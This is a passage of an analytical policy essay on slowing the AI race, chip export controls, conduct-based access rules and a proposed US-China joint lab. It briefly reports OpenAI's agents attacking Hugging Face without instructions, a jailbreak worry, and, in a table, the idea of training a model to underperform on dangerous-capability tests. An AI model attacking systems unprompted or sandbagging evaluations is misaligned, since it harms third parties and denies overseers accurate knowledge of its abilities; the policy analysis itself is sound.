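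Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he might extend the delay. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. It also points out that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October. This is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

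Postponing a training run by six weeks may add very little time for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, models how such measures would affect the arrival of dangerous capabilities. His median estimate is that the postponement delays them by only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

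Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A short wait repeated with every model could therefore delay progress more than a single long one. These estimates come from one forecasting model and are very uncertain, but they are a reason not to count companies' announced delays in full as time gained.

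People also disagree about how much time would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He says extra time would have been wasted in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers. He thinks today's models are capable enough to be worth studying.

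His estimate of how far China is behind covers at most the lower end of that year or two, even if every American company waited. The rest would have to come from a longer lead over China or from Chinese cooperation. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic hopes to secure with tighter export controls, would be about the right length if American companies used it to wait.

Lifland thinks the world needs many years, far longer than any plausible American lead, and therefore probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that America was serious, then try hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing.

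### Attempts to slow down together

The idea that AI developers might agree to stop is older than the present efforts. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper proposing that developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, describes four ways to organise it:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- The developers sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions.
- They all hire the same auditor, and all pause if any one of their models fails its tests.
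- The law requires them to run the tests and to pause.

Much of the effort in 2026 was aimed at moving beyond voluntary measures. When Anthropic endorsed the option of a pause in June, it also said its research institute would explore with others how to coordinate one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026).

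The petition from frontier developers' employees, Pacing the Frontier, followed in July. It says that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz notes in endorsing it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. The petition didn't increase anyone's usable lead, though it may have made later steps easier.

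Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why staff support might not be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. A lot of money is also at stake, since roughly 40% of the American stock market's value now rests on expectations about AI.

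Amodei's September essay went further than the petition by calling for AI companies to slow down now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably since the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check what it is doing. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
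2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He warned that some of this would be legally difficult without the government's help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The second step would extend the usable lead. The first makes it possible, because a company that is waiting needs to know whether its rivals are waiting too. The third would matter most to people who, like Lifland, think a year is too short.

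Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the essay but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect against harmful customers but would not change the race inside the laboratories. Alberto also lists Hassabis among the supporters, but not Zuckerberg.

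The governments were less welcoming. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude the country from governing the technology. Amodei had given some basis for this criticism. He insisted that a slowdown mustn't let Beijing overtake and that chip restrictions should continue, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

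Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unrestrained race is likely to lead to terrible outcomes. But Karpf distrusts Anthropic's chief executive, who asked everyone to slow down when the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that froze the companies' positions would suit the leading company. It could still make the world safer, but Karpf's objection is a good reason for someone else to write the terms.

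On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more detailed plan. OpenAI's essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and company president Greg Brockman, calls for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Amodei's second essay calls for a law with five elements, including compulsory tests, a government power to block the training or use of dangerous models, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve its successors.

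The plans differ mainly in who would enforce them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies and doesn't specify who would check it, where the first limit would be or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because one company that doesn't comply could endanger everyone, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He doesn't say how capable a model would have to be for the government to block it. Of the options in *Coordinated Pausing*, OpenAI wants the signed agreement and Anthropic wants the law.

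OpenAI proposes to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from training models to reason step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which it calculates with its own code. A limit that each company measures for itself would be a weak basis for mutual trust.

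OpenAI's experience shows the need for a shared rule. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models in September for safety work, at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. That pause and Anthropic's delay count against the claim that competition makes any delay impossible, since both leading companies gave up time voluntarily. But each company chose the length of its own delay, and neither got a promise from its rivals in return.

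A compulsory waiting period would bind careless American companies too. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. These delays are shorter than Amodei's estimate of how far China trails, so American companies could probably follow the rule and stay ahead. Without the rule, a company that chose to wait as long might fall behind an American rival.

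### What safety rules cost

Many opponents of AI regulation argue that it would help China win. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to calculate how much it would help. He started from an estimate that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks amounts to a lead of one to two years.

He then estimated the cost of rules like California's and New York's. By his estimate, METR and Apollo Research, a similar nonprofit, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He supposed OpenAI would spend $25 million to do similar work itself. Training its next big model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the true cost to perhaps 1%. He allowed another 1% for the outside audits and chip tracking that campaigners might ask for next.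 With both costs included, safety rules would reduce a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8 times.

If a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years, as Alexander estimates, and time grows with the logarithm of that advantage, a 2% cost equals a loss of about three to six days. Even that may overstate the loss, because the rules could also help America. Stricter security would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal models, and chip tracking would make chips harder to smuggle. Alexander thinks it is too early to tell whether safety rules would shorten or lengthen the American lead.

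The gap between American companies is smaller than the gap between the United States and China, so the same delay can matter more. Alexander considers the possibility that his estimate is ten times too low and that a rule costs 10%. That would mean a delay of 15 to 30 days, which is a small part of a one-year lead but a third to two thirds of a six-week lead over the nearest American rival. A company that accepted this delay alone could lose much of its position. If the law imposed it on every American company, their order would hardly change and the lead over China would shrink by a few weeks.

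His calculation is therefore a good answer to people who oppose ordinary safety rules because of China, and a good argument for making those rules compulsory. It doesn't show that a long delay would have little effect on the American lead. A year's pause by American companies alone would use up the whole lead on Amodei's figures, and Alexander himself notes that most people who want a pause want China to join it. He also points out that China is mainly trying to catch up in making chips, so a treaty that stopped both countries from building AI but let China keep building chip factories would leave China in a stronger position when it ended.

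### Adding political use

Loss of control is only part of the case for an American lead. The rest is what a government might do with a superintelligence that obeys. To include it, let *u* be the harm a government would be expected to do with a controlled system, as a fraction of the harm from losing control. If *u* is 100%, a dictatorship with superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. The contribution of each developer to the total expected harm becomes

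*w* × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *u*).

This is the earlier *p* × *V* calculation expressed as a loss, with *p* = 1 − *d* and *V* = 1 − *u*.

The next table uses the same invented risks and assumes, for now, that the American government would do no harm. It shows the value of *u* for China above which an American lead is the better choice, and the value at which moving ten percentage points of probability from China to America is worth as much as moving ten points from the careless American company to the careful one.

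| Chances of leading (careful, middling, careless) | *u* for China at which an American lead breaks even | *u* for China at which country matters as much as developer |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0% | 29% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 1.4% | 44% |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 14% | 57% |

Even a low estimate of the harm from a controlled Chinese superintelligence is enough to justify preferring an American lead. If the careless company is certain to be the American leader, someone who thinks a controlled Chinese superintelligence would do more than 14% as much harm as losing control should still prefer America. The thresholds rise if the American government would also do harm. If *u* is 10% for the United States, the figure in the middle row rises from 1.4% to 11%, so the case for an American lead depends on the Chinese government doing more harm than the American one.

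The choice of country matters as much as the choice of American developer only if someone gives much more weight to the harm of Chinese control. In the first row, they would have to think it was nearly a third as bad as extinction. Many people who fear a permanent dictatorship do think so. If they set *u* at 100% for China, moving ten points from China to America saves 8 points. Moving ten points between the two American companies saves 3 points, whatever the value of *u* for China.

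The calculation also gives every American company the same *u*, which would be wrong if an owner could keep personal control of a superintelligence. Altman has warned that power could concentrate in a single person or company, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Suppose *u* were 30% for both the careless American company and China. The expected harm would be 58% if the American company led and 51% if China did, so the careless company would again be the worse choice. To rule this out, an advocate of an American lead has to show that courts, elections or the company's own staff could stop such an owner.

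## Chip export controls and measures tied to a developer's conduct

Whether a longer American lead lowers the risk of losing control of AI depends partly on which American company gains most from it. Chip export controls apply regardless of which company that is. They weaken the Chinese rivals of every American developer, but they may also leave more chips for American buyers, which helps only the companies that get those chips.

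### Where the unsold chips go

Export controls give American buyers more chips only when chips are scarce. When Nvidia can sell everything its suppliers make, a processor it can't sell in China goes to another customer, at a slightly lower price than if Chinese companies could bid. When Nvidia has spare capacity, it makes fewer processors, and American developers benefit only from weaker competition.

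Rents suggest that large clusters of chips were scarce in late 2026. Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire* reports Musk's claim that rents are rising for the large connected clusters used in training and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 processors. Musk has a reason to say this, since he rents out large clusters through SpaceX, but his contracts are consistent with it. According to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia processors. That is roughly $3,800 a month for each processor. In June, Google agreed to pay about $920 million a month for around 110,000 processors, or roughly $8,400 each. Anthropic's share includes older chips, which probably explains part of the difference.

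It is harder to tell how many chips the controls free up for other buyers. Because of the January cap on sales of H200s and similar chips to China, halting those sales completely would free up at most half as many of these chips as Americans already buy. The number is probably lower, because Beijing was reluctant to let its companies buy them. Extra chips also don't help a company that can't run them. On SpaceX's October earnings call, Musk named power, cooling and electrical equipment as the constraints on its growth, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

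The chips that export controls allow to be sold go mostly to the buyers who will pay the most. In 2026 this has favoured companies with good safety scores, such as Anthropic, because customers also want their models. If a future Grok model made xAI the richest developer, the chips would go to xAI under the same controls.

### Who uses the largest data centre

The company that owns AI chips is not always the only one using them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres through satellite images and company filings, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site has the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and enough electricity for 946 megawatts of equipment. SpaceX's AI division owns the chips but shares them with Anthropic and with Cursor, a maker of coding software. Anthropic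 is the only user of the older Colossus 1, which is about a quarter of the size, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

| Company | What it uses | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | Up to $120.5 billion, running into 2029 |
| Google | About 110,000 of SpaceX's Nvidia processors | About $920 million a month, October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Cursor | Part of Colossus 2 | Computing power in exchange for data and intellectual property; SpaceX has since bought the company |
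| SpaceX's AI division | Part of Colossus 2 | Owner |

Anthropic's May contracts gave it at most about a quarter of the processors in Colossus 2. More than 220,000 of the 325,000 processors it contracted for were in Colossus 1, leaving at most 105,000 of the roughly 440,000 in Colossus 2. By November, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, so its share of SpaceX's computing power has probably grown a lot.

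SpaceX described the rental to investors as a way to make money from unused capacity. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Chips that the lowest-scoring American developer couldn't use well therefore went to the highest-scoring one. This is a reason to doubt that giving xAI more chips always makes it more dangerous.

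The arrangement also helps SpaceX, which owns xAI. SpaceX reported that one customer accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. Total revenue was $14.58 billion, so that customer's share was about $5 billion, almost a third of what SpaceX's AI division invested that quarter. Anthropic is helping to pay for data centres that xAI could later use. Musk expects SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, up from 1.7 in September 2026. The fixed periods in Anthropic's contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice and SpaceX could take the chips back for Grok.

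The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Sites used by Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each been the largest. Because the largest site changes so often and companies rent from their rivals, a list of the largest sites is a poor guide to which developer has the most computing power.

### What cheaper computing power does to safety

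Extra computing power could make a company's AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how the company uses it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this with a model of companies racing to build a powerful AI system. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams have a fixed capability. Here, companies buy theirs. Each pays a price *r* for every unit of computing power, and uses an amount *X*ₚ to improve performance and an amount *X*ₛ to improve safety:

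*p* = *B* × *X*ₚᵝ

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛᵅ × *p*⁻ᶿ

*B* and *A* measure how well the company turns computing power into performance *p* and safety *s*. *β* and *α* set how quickly each grows with spending. *θ* sets the size of the safety tax, the extra cost of making a capable system safe. If *θ* is large, every gain in performance makes safety much harder to achieve. *s* is the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

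A company's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. The winner receives 1 if there is no disaster, and every company loses *d* if there is one. Jensen and colleagues use a computer to find the point where no company would gain by changing its own spending.

When two identical companies pay the same price for computing power, raising that price makes disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a fall in price lets each company buy four times as much computing power, which it divides as before. Each company's chance of avoiding a disaster then falls from 80% to about 74% if *θ* is 1.5, but rises to about 85% if *θ* is 0.5.

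If export controls make chips cheaper in the United States, they could raise or lower the risk. Jensen and colleagues cite as a hopeful sign an experiment in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew. But they say that researchers know much less about how safety grows with computing power than about how performance does, and a harmless chatbot is weak evidence that people could control a superintelligence.

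They also consider a discount for only one of two companies. If the discount is large enough, the other company can no longer compete, so the favoured company can stop racing and spend on safety, and the risk of disaster approaches zero. A smaller discount can increase the risk, because the race continues and the favoured company's better performance makes safety harder.

Export controls resemble a discount for American companies, since they make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese ones. If the comparison holds, controls that leave Chinese developers a few months behind could be worse than no controls, while controls that put them out of the race could be much better. But the model's most reassuring result holds only if a single company is favoured, and the American companies would still be racing one another even if no Chinese developer could compete. Jensen and colleagues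 add that the result may not hold if companies gain from better AI even without competition, as companies that sell AI do.

The model gives only limited support for favouring a careful developer. Jensen and colleagues define a cautious company as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is almost effortless, it is better to give the cautious company the discount. If the companies differ only somewhat in caution, giving the cautious one the discount often makes disaster more likely. The less cautious company falls behind and cuts corners to catch up, and the cautious company may not spend enough extra on safety to compensate. If the less cautious company gets the discount, it is under less pressure, and its cautious rival won't cut as many corners to keep up.

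A similar result holds when the more cautious company is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. In that case, under many assumptions, it is better to help the less cautious company. By this reasoning, selling chips to Anthropic more cheaply than to OpenAI could increase the risk, whereas favouring Anthropic over a company that dismissed the danger altogether would be more likely to reduce it. It isn't clear whether xAI is closer to OpenAI or to such a company.

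None of these discounts depends on what a company does after receiving it. Jensen and colleagues leave for future research the case where a company promises a certain level of safety in return for cheap computing power. They also tested their claims on many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. The companies in their model value safety only because a disaster is costly and ruins the prize, so the results may not apply to a developer that cares about safety for its own sake.

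### The defence of uniform controls

The main safety argument for the controls is that the world is better off when fewer people control very powerful AI, and this argument doesn't require the controls to help every American developer equally. Zilan Qian objects to presenting the policy as AI safety in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. Someone who works on export controls replied in *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, which summarizes much of Qian's argument.

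According to the reply, Qian describes Americans who tell Chinese colleagues about their research on export controls and assume the colleagues will approve. She thinks calling the controls "AI safety" damages the cause of safety in China and elsewhere, because a China that feels contained has less reason to adopt the safety practices Americans recommend. She sums up the bias with the phrase "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend on their position.

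The reply accepts that the Americans in these stories behaved foolishly, but attributes this to a mistake in their reasoning. Everyone wants to avoid extinction, and keeping powerful AI in fewer hands might help, but people disagree about whose. The controls can therefore reduce the risk and still create losers who have no reason to support them. The reply also argues that the United States can contain China and cooperate with it at the same time, because different organisations do each job. For instance, RAND and the American government work on the controls, while METR and Concordia AI lead the discussions with China. The reply compares this to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons while working with other countries on the safety of nuclear power.

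The argument for having fewer developers at the frontier applies to American companies as well as Chinese ones. The controls may keep some Chinese developers away from the frontier, but they leave at least five American companies near it, and cheaper chips could allow more to reach it. Someone persuaded by this argument should also want fewer American developers at the frontier, or tighter limits on the careless ones.

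The reply also concedes part of Qian's case. It finds no clear safety reason to stop Chinese companies from building frontier models, because current models seem well below the dangerous level. It suggests that the United States could ban chip sales but let Chinese companies rent computing power, with some monitoring for dangerous work. Washington's November rule on rented chips went in the opposite direction. The reply's view of current models is harder to defend given Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking.

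Supporters of controls also want to gain time for safety work, which depends on American companies agreeing to wait. Another argument for controls is that China has more reason to accept a joint pause if it expects to lose the race, so sending it chips before a deal would give away leverage. That argument seems sound but incomplete, because Chinese officials may see the controls as evidence that Washington wants to win and doubt that it would ever pause.

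Uniform controls are also relatively simple to enforce, because officials need to know where a buyer has its headquarters, not how well it tests its models. Smuggling, foreign subsidiaries, rented chips and changes of policy complicate enforcement, but it is still much easier to establish that Alibaba is Chinese than to assess how careful it is. Chatham House calls Washington's recent approach inconsistent and points out that each change disrupts planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies are deeply involved in making chips.

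The controls may also push Chinese developers closer to the state's priorities, according to an argument Lawfare published in May 2026. A company that can't buy American chips has more reason to keep officials happy. The state already has strong control over these companies. To register a chatbot, they have to document where their training data came from, pass tests covering 31 kinds of risk, and file a plan for dealing with forbidden answers.

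On the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler objects that the controls make sense only for someone who is very confident that superintelligence built in the United States would turn out well, and less confident about China. But a supporter only has to think that the American outcome would be better by enough to outweigh the controls' drawbacks. The objection is stronger against people who expect every developer to lose control, because they have reason to support the controls only if these delay superintelligence or help bring about an agreement.

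### Two actions against Anthropic

The US government can already act against a single AI company. It did so twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic, the top scorer in the safety index.

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials call this an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence without setting a public rule for everyone. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, reports that the apparent causes were a worry about a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic took the models offline for all users. The Commerce Department then lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council.

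The order was unusual because export law deals with transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. Tech Policy Press points out that the government applied that law to a service customers anywhere can reach at any time. CEPA, a policy institute, published an article by a critic who thought officials had overstated the danger and that the sudden ban and its sudden end made American suppliers look unreliable. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can't use such controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, and note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model the day after the order.

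Anthropic's safeguards do not seem to have been the weakest in the industry, since those on Fable 5 held up far better in FAR.AI's tests than those on xAI's Grok 4.5. Before those tests, Anthropic might have fixed the weakness that alarmed officials. The officials might also have reasoned that jailbreaking a very capable model matters more than jailbreaking a weaker one. That would be a sensible rule, but it would affect the leading developer first, however careful that developer was.

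Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over surveillance and autonomous weapons began when the department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic refused, and in March the department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let it exclude Anthropic's products from military contracts. Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

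In August, Anthropic won its case in California against its designation as a supply chain risk. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found the designation to be unlawful retaliation against the company. The law concerns the danger that an adversary might compromise a military system. The judge decided that such a danger requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none.

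On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic in the other case. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, and the majority decided that it didn't require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

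This evidence has weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The department also skipped a legally required procedure before making its decision, but the court called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company had spoken publicly about AI safety.

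The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

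Neither action depended on a comparison of developers' safety. The June order concerned the possible misuse of one company's models, and the Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting how others could use its AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the appeals court's reading may let officials use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to set fewer limits.

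Neither case involved a safety audit, so they can't show how officials would use a rule based on one. But they do show that a government can use its power to single out companies against a careful one, because the most capable models attract attention and a company that sets limits will sometimes refuse its customers. The Pentagon case is also relevant to the argument that American courts restrain the government. Anthropic could sue the Defense Department and win under one law, but the department still got most of what it wanted under the other.

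### Making access depend on conduct

A measure that treats developers differently based on their safety practices requires evidence and someone to assess it, and companies will look for ways to pass the assessment without becoming safer. The table compares the main proposals.

| Measure | Who would judge | Evidence | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only for companies that pass an audit | Commerce Department, relying on outside auditors | Audit reports and records of training runs | Choose a lenient auditor, or rent chips from a company that passed |
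| Cloud computing on the same condition | The cloud provider, or a regulator | Test results and records of use | Split the work among several providers, or build its own data centre |
| Public contracts for careful developers | The agency that buys the AI | Tests of the product and the terms of sale | Sell the government a careful version and take more risk elsewhere |
| Licences for the most capable models | A regulator | Tests before training, use or release | Train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities |
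| Outside evaluators inside companies | The evaluators | The same access as employees | Keep sensitive work from them, or restrict what they publish |

The Commerce Department could start by changing the November rule's exemption for American companies to require a safety audit instead of the present reports. An audit would need an outside standard, because developers write their own frameworks and can choose standards as weak as xAI's for lying.

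A condition on chips would have to apply to the company that uses them as well as the buyer. If the department refused new chips to SpaceX because of xAI's safety record, it would also restrict the supply to Anthropic and Google, which both rent from SpaceX. If it checked only the buyer, xAI could rent from a company that had passed.

Offering computing power only for safety work would raise a different problem, because a company could respond by using less of its own for safety. Suppose a company has 100 units and uses 20 for safety and 80 for performance. A government gives it 10 more units that it can use only for safety. The company can cut its own contribution to 10 units, so that safety still gets 20 and performance gets 90. It would have obeyed every condition while speeding up the race. To prevent this, the government would need to check the total computing power the company uses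 for safety or, better, the safety it achieves.

Penalties might work better than rewards in some cases. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier model by Han and others in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes could go too far and hold back useful innovation. That model did not include foreign competition, and a government worried about China would hesitate to tax its own companies.

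A cloud provider has a conflict of interest if it judges a competitor. SpaceX already claims the power to judge Anthropic. Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide computing power to companies taking "the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", and reserved the right to take it back if their AI harms humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk, who owns the lowest-scoring American developer, would then be judging Anthropic, the highest-scoring one, without a published standard.

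Public contracts help safety only if the buyer values caution. A health agency might pay more for a well-tested model, but the Defense Department wanted fewer restrictions than Anthropic would accept. To reward careful developers through contracts, a government would first have to stop its own agencies from penalising them for their caution.

Licensing avoids some of these problems because a regulator can give every company the same test. How well it works depends heavily on the test, though. A developer can pass China's registration test without showing that its model is under control. To improve on the June order, the blocking power in Amodei's proposed law would need a public threshold, published reasons and a right of appeal.

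Outside evaluators might get the best evidence, because they could see unpublished models and results. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit them, but these are the two highest-scoring companies, so voluntary access will reveal least about the developers of greatest concern. The evaluators also have no power to stop a project. They would be more useful if a regulator could act on their findings, or if they could confirm to rivals that a company was keeping its promise to wait.

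A rule based only on conduct would let Chinese developers qualify for chips too. Z.ai, which answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, might pass an audit that xAI failed. Someone worried mainly about accidents could accept this. Someone worried about what Beijing would do with a superintelligence would want to keep the controls on China and add conditions for American companies, and the two policies are compatible.

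### A joint American-Chinese laboratory

A joint laboratory would replace part of the competition between developers. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging one of the most successful American developers with one of the most successful Chinese ones, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, to form "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investments to it, so that it could hire the best researchers and acquire the most computing power in the world.

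Goldstein and Salib think disarmament is unrealistic because AI has huge civilian benefits. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something else, but a country that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicine and science that AI could produce. A country that shares a model gives up almost nothing, because software can run in two places at once. If both countries always had the best model, neither would gain a decisive military advantage or feel pressure to attack before the other pulled ahead. They also expect a joint laboratory to have less reason to neglect alignment than two racing countries would.

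The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it separately to each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a government that can't run many copies.

Each government could judge the joint laboratory through its own researchers there, but would find it harder to learn what the other country was doing elsewhere. A government could send good researchers to the laboratory while secretly building something better, and Goldstein and Salib recognise that the plan works only if the joint laboratory stays the best in the world. Inspectors would still need to look for hidden data centres, as they would under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

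In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a single company with overwhelming resources can be very safe, and a joint US-Chinese laboratory comes closest to being such a company. But it would have to outspend Anthropic, Google and xAI as well as Alibaba, or the two governments would have to restrict their own companies. Dividing computing power equally would also require sending China large numbers of chips, which would end the export controls in their present form. Chinese leaders would then get a powerful model that obeyed them, which is what many supporters of the controls most want to prevent.

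Goldstein and Salib choose the laboratory's founders for their success rather than their safety practices. DeepSeek had the lowest score of any American or Chinese company in the summer safety index. A merger might spread OpenAI's better safety habits to DeepSeek's staff, but it could also produce a laboratory with the most computing power in the world and only average caution. The two governments could reduce that risk by choosing the partners partly on their safety records, though someone would first have to audit DeepSeek.
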